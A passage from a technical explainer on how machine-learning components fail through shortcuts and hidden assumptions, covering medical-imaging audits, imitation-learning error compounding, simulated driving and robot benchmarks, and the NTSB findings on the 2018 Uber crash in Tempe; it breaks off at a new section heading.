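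When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost about half of their predictive performance. The researchers then looked for other explanations, but the gap was the same with simpler networks and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first computed saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive image. Of 1,000 control swaps using random patches of the same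 size, four raised the negative image's odds by more than the letter swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds by as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

These numbers show that a medically meaningless edit can reverse a diagnosis. They come from individual images, so they don't measure how much of the networks' overall accuracy depended on the letters.

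### Surgical ink

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured how ink marks around skin lesions, a misleading cue, affected a neural network's diagnoses. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 images and was already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink. Each lesion was compared with itself, so the design comes close to changing only one feature of the input.

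The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles without ink and 58 with it. It also caught all 23 melanomas instead of 22, because the ink generally raised the scores. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because a rise shared by all scores does not change their ranking. A team that tracked only AUC could easily have missed the more than threefold increase in false alarms.

The network's performance depended on how a clinic marked skin, which the clinic would have no reason to suspect. If doctors had mostly marked melanomas in the images used for the original test, the ink would have improved the network's score on that test. Marking benign moles broke the association between ink and melanoma.

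Cropping the marked photographs down to the mole reduced the false alarms to 3, far fewer than the 17 without any ink. Cropping must therefore have changed something besides the ink, perhaps by enlarging the mole or removing the surrounding skin. It is a promising precaution, but a poor way to measure the effect of ink.

### A road without cars

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, audited a network that labels every pixel of a scene as road, pavement, car and so on. They erased one object at a time, used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background, and compared the labels in the rest of the picture before and after. Erasing a car noticeably changed the road labels in 21% of cases and the pavement labels in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of a road as pavement after they erased the car.

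The unstated assumption was that streets contain cars. The average score on the ordinary test set did little to expose it, because it combined the 258 street images that contained cars with the 149 that did not. Scoring the two groups separately shows the problem on real, unedited photographs. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline, the network scored 0.67 for pavements in images with cars and 0.40 in images without. Some of that gap may exist because scenes without cars are harder in other ways.

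Erasing objects can leave artefacts that confuse a network by themselves. Shetty and colleagues argue that artefacts do not explain their result, because artefacts should have disturbed all the other classes, while most erasures had no effect on most of them. The images came from a general collection of scenes, and the network was not part of a vehicle, so the result is better evidence of how such a dependency arises than of how often cars on the market have it.

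### Available cues and used cues

Some audits establish only that the data contain a cue. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained on backgrounds alone identified the class of the removed object in 40 to 50% of images, against 11% for random guessing, so the backgrounds are informative. To measure how much an ordinary network uses them, the researchers put objects on new backgrounds and compared the network's accuracy on backgrounds from the right class and from random classes.

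The same distinction applies to a famous detail of the pneumonia study. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and its appearance varies by hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network used this token, but that network's task was to identify the hospital, not to detect pneumonia. It got all but 14 of the 30,450 NIH and Mount Sinai test images right. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would probably have achieved little.

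Developers can also audit a dataset before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks as detectors of particular cues, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the rest, a model trained on that dataset could use the cue as a shortcut. The method found both cues in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had combined one of the three, a Spanish collection, with negative images from another source in the same region, and networks trained on the combination still generalised poorly. Finding neither cue in a dataset does not rule out other shortcuts, or shortcuts introduced when someone later merges it with another dataset.

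Saliency maps are weaker evidence than edits, because a map that highlights the right object does not prove that the network relied on it. *Lost in Context* (2024) describes an image in which the map highlights a sofa while the lakeside surroundings influence the prediction.

A network can score well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. If COVID-19 rates differed between men and women at both the training hospital and the new one, a network could score well at both by using sex as a cue. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapse may do well at every hospital but miss the patients who have not yet been treated.

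### Newer and larger models

The problem has outlasted the first COVID-19 systems. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on a second set of patients from the hospital that had supplied its training data. The two collection periods overlapped, but the second ran almost a year longer. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so naming the hospital was not enough to specify the conditions. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* judged, from earlier studies rather than a new measurement, that shortcut learning was still a major reason why few radiological models had been fit for clinical use, and that it was not limited to COVID-19 or to certain architectures.

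Recent work on driving replaces edited photographs with computer-generated scenes. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) presents 105,500 rendered images of 211 kinds of traffic sign. A tester can change one parameter of a scene, such as the lighting, and measure how sensitive a classifier is to it, without the traces that erasing an object from a photograph leaves. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) uses six generated training sets for traffic-sign recognition that differ only in how much the camera varies and how closely the background correlates with the sign. If two networks trained on these sets rely on backgrounds to different degrees, the difference in the data is the likely reason. However, rendered images may lack cues that real cameras produce, so a network that passes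 could still rely on a shortcut on the road.

Large-scale pretraining seems to change the problem without removing it. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks both started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) compared 32 networks, some trained on up to a billion images. The more powerful networks extracted more information from backgrounds alone, but they also recognised objects more reliably when the background was missing or replaced. A large pretrained network may therefore be better at finding a shortcut and less dependent on it. These results predate the current generation of pretrained networks, so they give little reason to assume that a component built on one would pass the hospital or street tests above. Large pretrained models can still be unreliable on unfamiliar data, as the seed-dependent speech recogniser described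 earlier was.

### Which training choice was responsible?

An audit of a finished model rarely shows which training choice made it rely on the wrong cue. The skin-lesion study suggests that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training, but nobody retrained the network to check. Choices other than the training data could also contribute. Zech and colleagues suspect that shrinking X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, as they did, removes signs of disease and so makes a network depend more on irrelevant cues.

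Removing a cue also does not prove that it was the only one. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that isolated the lungs and classified only that region, which excluded text and image corners. Its saliency maps matched the areas radiologists consider important, but the experiments still revealed a bias from the database.

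Researchers can address these doubts by intervening on a suspected cause to test it. Zech and colleagues did this for the difference in pneumonia rates between sites. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site, and trained the same kind of network on each set. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the sites. The last column of the table applies the formula above to a program whose only input is the hospital.

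| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, held-out test | AUC, Indiana | AUC from the hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

When pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were equal, the held-out score almost exactly matched the score in Indiana. As the rates diverged, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because it depends on the same 39 pneumonia images. The architecture, loss and optimiser stayed the same, so pooling the two hospitals' data without balancing their rates was a cause of the inflated score. The experiment did not test whether a different loss or architecture would have prevented the problem.

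Shetty and colleagues retrained the street network on images with objects erased and added a loss penalty for still detecting the erased objects. Erasing an object then disturbed the road labels in 9% of cases, down from 21%, and the pavement labels in 14%, down from 22%. On real images without cars, the pavement score rose from 0.40 to 0.46, still well below the retrained network's 0.65 on images with cars.

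In a second experiment, they trained networks to list the objects in a photograph. Let $S_i(I - c_j)$ be the network's score for object $i$ after someone has erased object $j$ from image $I$. They added the penalty

$$L_h(I) = \sum_i \max\left[0,\; S_i(I - c_i) - \min_{j \neq i} S_i(I - c_j)\right]$$

which is zero only if, for every object, the score is at least as high in each image that still contains the object as in the image without it. The original network violated this condition in 34% of cases. For computer mice, the figure was 95%, although the network detected mice well in the ordinary test, so it mostly relied on whatever surrounds a mouse on a desk. Adding edited images to the training data under the ordinary loss reduced the overall figure only to 32%, a difference small enough to come from the random seed. With the penalty, it fell to 25%, and to 36% for mice, while average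 precision on the ordinary test stayed at 0.60. The version with the penalty also saw more edited copies of each image, so the loss may not deserve all the credit.

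## Closed-loop experiments: how a wrong output becomes a hazard

The audits tested the hospital and street networks on a fixed collection of images, so a mistake on one image had no effect on the next. A vehicle or robot operates in a closed loop, where a mistake can change the next input. In closed-loop experiments, researchers let the component drive a car or move a robot arm, usually in a simulator, and count collisions or failed tasks instead of wrong answers.

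A network that steers a car by camera can create unfamiliar inputs through its own errors, even when the road and weather stay the same. Suppose the network was trained on recordings of drivers who stayed in the middle of the lane, and at 20 m/s it points the car one degree too far to the right. The car drifts sideways at 35 centimetres a second. If the lane leaves 85 centimetres to spare on each side, the wheels reach the line in about two and a half seconds. The camera now shows a view along the edge of the road, which is rare in the recordings, and the network may make a larger error there and steer even further out.

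### How errors compound

The network in this example learned by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which ordinary supervised training fits a network to an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of its errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Write $J$ for the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat{\pi}$ for the network. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

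$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. A held-out test on recorded drives estimates this same number.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and a run has 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving at ten frames a second. If each mistake adds at most 1 to the loss and doesn't affect later steps, the expected extra loss is at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. If mistakes compound, it can be as high as $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$.

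*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally by saying that the network never recovers from its first mistake and incurs the full cost at every remaining step. For a network that errs with probability 0.001 at each step, the expected cost is 4.9. The expected cost reaches 10 only if the errors come early. For example, a network that errs on the first step in 10% of runs, and otherwise copies the expert perfectly, also has an average error of 0.001, but each run with that early error costs 100.

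The bound assumes that each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and that any departure from the expert's action counts as an error. It assumes nothing about the network's behaviour in situations the expert never encountered, so it has to allow for the worst case there. It therefore gives a reason to be cautious about held-out scores, but it is a poor forecast of accidents. Since a run of $T$ steps can't cost more than $T$, the bound is uninformative at this error rate for any drive longer than 100 seconds.

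Real systems often recover from a wrong action. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total when the expert takes over afterwards. With $u = 5$, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. However, $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate in the situations that the network's own actions lead to, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert. In their method, DAgger, the network acts, the expert labels the resulting situations with the action to take, and these examples are added to the training set. On a public road, this would mean letting the network get into dangerous situations before anyone could label them.

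### The loss and the type of action

Ross and Bagnell take the error per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the error left after training on $n$ demonstrations depends on the loss. If training counts the steps on which the network disagrees with the expert, the guaranteed limit on how much worse the network performs than the expert grows in proportion to $T^2/n$. With the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy that most classifiers already use, the limit grows in proportion to $T/n$, so making the task ten times longer raises it tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

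The improvement comes from scoring whole runs. The logarithmic loss summed over a run measures the probability the network assigns to the complete demonstration, so training controls the chance that the network departs from the expert at any point in the run. Until the first departure, the network and the expert are in identical situations, so the chance of a departure is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the network's, and the calculation doesn't need a term for the shift between the two distributions. The figure of 10 may still hold for a network with an error of 0.001 per step, but under this loss the error per step tends to fall as the demonstrations get longer, because each one then contains more examples.

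This result from Foster and colleagues requires that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, that the network use the same weights at every step, and that some setting of those weights reproduce the expert exactly. If the expert's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Human drivers' actions do vary, and drivers also respond to things the camera misses, such as a siren. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks, consistent with the theory, but the expert in both was a trained program.

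All of this also assumes that the network can match the expert's action exactly. That is possible when the choice is between "brake" and "don't brake". For a steering angle, 2.00 degrees and 2.01 degrees are different actions, so a network could disagree with the expert at every step and still drive well. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures errors by their size instead. It shows that, for some tasks, the error in use exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even if the machine is stable (small disturbances die out by themselves) and both the expert and the network are smooth and predictable.

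If a network adds one millimetre of deviation at each step and the accumulated deviation shrinks by 10% per step, the total never exceeds a centimetre. If the deviation instead grows by 10% per step, the first millimetre alone becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert, that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations. Each expert keeps its own machine stable but would destabilise the other, so a network that imitates well must destabilise one of them. A network that does nothing would be safe on both, but it would imitate badly. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a difficult system of this kind. Behaviour cloning with squared error drifted badly, and in the long run sending no commands worked better than any of the learned controllers.

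The proof's conditions do not hold for some training choices. A network can output four or eight actions at a time and execute them without a new observation (action chunking), or it can draw its actions from a learned distribution that changes with the situation, as diffusion policies do. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than plain behaviour cloning, and chunking improved it further. The number of actions per output can determine whether small errors fade or grow. Plain behaviour cloning is also enough if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. But if the machine is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

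### Braking because the brake light is on

Compounding starts with a random slip, but a network can also fail systematically because it has learned to react to the consequences of the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard indicator lights up when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the brake almost always go together, so a network that brakes when the light is on has low error on both training and held-out data. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so when a pedestrian steps out, the light is off and the network does not brake.

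This is also a shortcut, but unlike the hospital tokens and green tints described earlier, it can fail without a new site or camera. The correlation breaks as soon as the network takes over driving from the expert.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on a hill-climbing car, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained pairs of networks with identical architectures on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. Both networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the network without the previous action approached the expert's performance, while the network with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the held-out error and the score in play.

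They found the same pattern in earlier results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who had trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

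A team that chose the network with the lower held-out error would have picked the one that drove worse. The network without history did better on all three driving measures, but the ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A network that sees a history of past frames can infer what the driver was just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes networks that repeat the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion. If a driver changes the pedals once every ten seconds and the recording has ten frames a second, 99% of the recorded actions repeat the one before. A network that always repeats the previous action is 99% accurate but never starts to brake. The frames on which the driver begins to brake matter most for safety, but they make up a tiny part of the loss.

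In the small tasks, there is good evidence that the wrong cue caused the loss of performance, because de Haan and colleagues intervened on it. They trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets and recorded which earned the most reward. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the correct inputs, and most of the lost performance came back. They did not repeat this for realistic driving. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also tests its remedy on simple control systems, two in all. *GABRIL* (2025) still treats causal confusion as a common problem and tries to reduce it by training networks on where people look.

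### Learned driving in a simulated town

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, tested a driving network in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The network received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn right", and it controlled the steering, throttle and brake. The training data came from a program that drove the car using the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. By default, the network trained on ten hours of this driving in one town.

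Their test, NoCrash, ends a drive at the first serious collision. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time. The table gives success rates in percent for their best network, with standard deviations over three repetitions of the test.

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 |
| Regular | 83 ± 0 | 56 ± 2 |
| Dense | 42 ± 2 | 24 ± 8 |

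On empty roads, the network's success rate fell by only 7 points in a new town with new weather. Going from empty roads to dense traffic lowered it by 55 points, even in the town where the network had trained. Testing only with new scenery would have missed the bigger problem of other road users. The success rates also somewhat overstate the network's performance, since running a red light counted as a failure only if it led to a crash.

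More training data did not reliably improve driving. Codevilla and colleagues compared training sets of 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, and in most conditions 10 hours gave the best results. One reason was what they call the inertia problem. When a car in the recordings is standing still, such as at a red light, it nearly always stays still in the next frame. The network learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating, so it sometimes stopped and never set off again. The share of drives that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, because the extra hours mostly repeated situations already in the data.

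To weaken this shortcut, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which made it more likely to use the camera input. Some cars still got stuck, but in the new town and weather the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads. It rose only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, where both figures varied by several points between repetitions.

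The random seed affected how the car failed. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks trained with the same data and settings but different seeds. In dense traffic in the new town, one used more throttle and ended more of its drives in collisions, often by running into the vehicle ahead. The other often stopped even when nothing threatened it, and more often ran out of time. A safety case would have to treat the two networks as different products. Across twelve training runs, they report a 42% variation in success rate in dense traffic, and 38% when every run started from the same ImageNet weights. In regular traffic, the shared weights helped more, reducing the figure from 26% to 12%. They call these figures a variance without explaining the percentage, so the figures are only a rough indication that the seed mattered a great deal.

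This experiment covers more of the chain from training choice to harm than the retraining experiments on images did, because changing the seed changed how often a simulated car crashed. It also revealed assumptions that nobody had deliberately built into the network. The training program drove at a steady 35 km/h on straight roads and never overtook or changed lanes. It braked according to exact distances from the simulator, which a network working from a single image can only estimate. Foster and colleagues' theorem requires that the network be able to reproduce the program's actions exactly, which it probably could not do. The trained network also reacted better to cars whose model and colour were more common in the training data.

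### Moving the camera or the robot

The CARLA network is small by current standards. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot arm movements. A common test for them is LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats these tasks with one condition changed at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of the objects. According to *StarVLA-α* (2026), the official rules require that a model train only on the standard tasks, with no adaptation to the changed conditions.

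*LIBERO-Plus* found that the OpenVLA model succeeded in 0.8% of tasks when the camera was moved and 3.5% when the starting position was changed. OpenVLA-OFT, a version with a revised fine-tuning recipe, reached 56.4% and 31.9%. The new recipe evidently helped, but it may also have improved performance on the unchanged tasks, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from robustness.

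Results from 2026 are higher but still uneven. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a single trained model on both versions of the benchmark, and it succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the 10,030 altered ones. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% for a model that also predicts how the scene will change. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements differently. The table gives their success rates in percent.

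| Model tested in | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Plus* (OpenVLA-OFT) | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7 | 66.0 | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| *RoboSeed* | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| *ΔWAM* | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 |

All four models perform well with new backgrounds but not with a moved camera. *RoboSeed* cautions that the changes are not equally severe, so a lower score for camera position does not prove that a model is inherently more sensitive to it. Still, a person would probably find a new background more striking than a slightly different viewpoint, so how unfamiliar an image looks to an engineer is a poor predictor of how a robot will behave.

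The starting position is particularly relevant to compounding errors, because an arm that starts in an unusual position faces the same problem as one that has strayed there through its own errors. *ΔWAM* reports a 96.2% success rate from unusual starting positions, which suggests that this weakness can largely be overcome, at least in simulation. However, the same model failed in about four of ten tasks when the camera was moved.

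*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* attributes part of the difficulty to expressing the robot's movements in coordinates fixed to the room, as many models do. If someone moves the camera around the table, a cup that appeared straight ahead now appears to one side, but the correct movement in room coordinates stays the same. A model that linked the cup's place in the image to a direction in the room will reach for the wrong spot. The paper's model instead outputs movements in a frame that depends on what it observes, and its largest gains came when the camera or the starting position changed.

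An average over all the changes can conceal a dangerous weakness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that ranked fourth of fourteen overall, with a success rate of about 70%. When the camera moved, its success rate fell 78.8 points to 9.8%. The overall rate also weights each change by the number of test cases, not by how often it happens. In a factory where the camera is bolted to the wall, the 9.8% matters only if something moves the camera, such as a forklift hitting the bracket.

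A second camera can also hide the weakness. Many of these robots have a camera on the wrist, which moves with the arm, so its view doesn't change when a tester moves the camera that watches the scene. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers masked the wrist camera during both training and testing, because a model could otherwise have relied on its unchanged view. They also tested a real robot with a camera position absent from its training data. Most other figures in this area come from simulation.

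### Delays and simulator settings

A closed loop can fail even if every single output is correct. Imagine an aircraft that taxis by camera. At each step, a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller removes half of that distance. If $e_k$ is the true offset at step $k$ and the estimate arrives $d$ steps late, then

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - 0.5\, e_{k-d}$$

Without a delay, an offset of 1 metre shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 metres. With a delay of three steps, the controller keeps correcting an offset that no longer exists. The aircraft swings to 1.25 metres on the other side, then to 1.5 metres on the original side, then to almost 1.8 metres on the other side again, and the swings keep growing. This happens even though the network estimates the offset perfectly in every image. A held-out test scores images one at a time and does not measure timing, so this network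 would get a perfect score with any delay.

Training a controller therefore involves an assumption about delay that the hardware has to satisfy. A team that trains the controller in a simulator where images arrive instantly has assumed zero delay. Choosing a larger network for its higher accuracy may lengthen the delay and make the aircraft less safe.

Simulators contain many other settings of this kind. Suppose a team trains a braking controller in a simulator that picks the road's friction at random between 0.6 and 0.9, and the controller learns to brake 40 metres before an obstacle. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². This is 34 metres at a friction of 0.6, so the car always stops in time. On an icy road with a friction of 0.2, the car would need 102 metres, and it hits the obstacle at 15.6 m/s, or 56 km/h. New simulated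 drives won't reveal the problem if their friction comes from the same range. A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 6 metres, which uses up the entire margin at a friction of 0.6, so with a slightly longer delay the car can crash even though the friction is within the training range.

Widening the range helps only with conditions that somebody thought to include. The CARLA experiments took place in two suburban towns with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, and Codevilla and colleagues leave the move from simulation to real streets as an open problem outside their study. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that common simulators are inflexible, so researchers often test only crude changes, such as turning day into night, replacing cups with bowls or sending a motorway planner to a roundabout. A mature system is more likely to fail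 because of something like a worn motor, a smeared lens or a driver who waves the car through, and a simulator leaves these out unless its developers program them. A simulated test can therefore give good evidence of a weakness, but it can't show how the system handles conditions that the simulator can't represent.

### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but dangerous

Some recognition failures are harmless. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone that encounters a breed of bird missing from its training data. The drone can safely overlook the bird if it is far away, but it will crash if it overlooks a tree directly ahead, even though a tree is a familiar object. A safety argument must therefore consider separately how much an input differs from the training data and how much harm an error would do.

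The same error can also be harmless or fatal depending on what the machine is doing. Missing an obstacle in one image may not matter to a slow drone, which gets another chance in the next frame. At high speed, one miss can make it impossible to avoid the obstacle. The planner sets the speed, so nobody can judge the danger from the network's accuracy alone. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a drone's makers might collect training data while it flies slowly and cautiously. If the planner later uses the resulting models to fly aggressively, it creates conditions under which those models are wrong.

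They therefore recommend judging the competence of the whole system instead of the accuracy of one component. The difference also matters for safety monitors, because a drone would be useless if its monitor raised an alarm for every unfamiliar bird.

Errors that occur together are much more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors. Training usually shuffles images from many trips, so sun, rain and fog alternate at random, whereas an actual trip mostly has one kind of weather. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog, and the car needs to detect a pedestrian in at least one of ten frames to brake in time. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames would be $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. If instead the detector misses the same 20% of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because their coats are grey, the chance is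 one in five, even though the accuracy per image is the same.

### The risk from one per cent of the time

A short calculation shows how much a rarely violated assumption can contribute to the overall risk. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians when an assumption holds, for example that the camera is clean, and 20% when it fails. If the assumption fails during 1% of operating time and pedestrians are equally common throughout, the overall miss rate is

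$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.00099 + 0.00200 = 0.00299$$

or about 0.3%. Two thirds of all misses happen in that 1% of the time.

A held-out test that contains only images from a clean camera will give a rate of 0.1%, because it leaves out the 1% of the time when the camera is dirty. A larger test of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. The real rate is three times as high. To find it, the team needs to know how often the camera gets dirty, which has to come from records of real operation, and how the detector performs when it does, which has to come from a stress test.

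A team that relies on the held-out score can also put its effort in the wrong place. If the engineers halve the miss rate for clean cameras, the held-out score improves from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the overall rate falls by only 17%. If they fit a washer that halves the time the camera spends dirty, the overall rate falls by a third, but the held-out score doesn't change.

Counting misses may still understate how much the 1% with a dirty lens matters. A dirty lens stays dirty from one frame to the next, so it is likely to cause long runs of misses. With a clean lens, a miss more often lasts only one frame. If so, the dirty lens, which accounts for two thirds of the misses, accounts for an even larger share of the pedestrians the car fails to detect in time.

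## Accident and recall investigations: which assumptions failed in use

Two US federal agencies publish detailed records of how automated vehicles fail in use. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes recall filings, which manufacturers write. Robotaxi companies own their fleets and update them remotely, so a recall may not require taking any cars to a workshop. Often the company has changed the software before it files.

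### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV being used to test an experimental Uber driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses data from the system to list how the system classified her from then on and where it predicted she would go.

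| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's way |
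| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For instance, the goal of a vehicle in a lane was to follow that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. Speed and direction can't be worked out from a single position, so the software treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving along the next lane.

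When the system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared false alarms, and the system did not alert the operator during it. By the end of the pause, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it began to slow only gradually. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

Those limits capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. At 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s, the SUV would have needed 1.4 seconds and 26 metres to reach full braking, then another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 42 metres. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, and 28 metres away at 1.5 seconds. The SUV could have stopped within its limits if the software had predicted her path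 correctly at that first bicycle classification and reacted at once.

The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it reports that the software gave such pedestrians no explicit goal but could predict a crossing from their observed speed, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The design therefore relied on the assumptions that people cross at crosswalks and that an object keeps its class. Both assumptions were part of the software around the classifier, and Uber later changed that software to keep an object's history after its class changed.

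Neither assumption appeared in the operational design domain. The SUV was on a dry, mapped route and within its 45 mph limit, and Uber had not restricted night driving. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times.

It is less clear why the classifier never settled on "pedestrian". The NTSB attributes this to where she crossed. The bicycle, the darkness or a shortage of similar scenes in the training data could also have contributed, and the timeline isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

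The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. Volvo simulated the approach with that braking active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The SUV avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the Volvo system would have performed. Still, the wrong predictions led to a death only after several other protections had failed or were missing.

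### A police officer hidden by traffic

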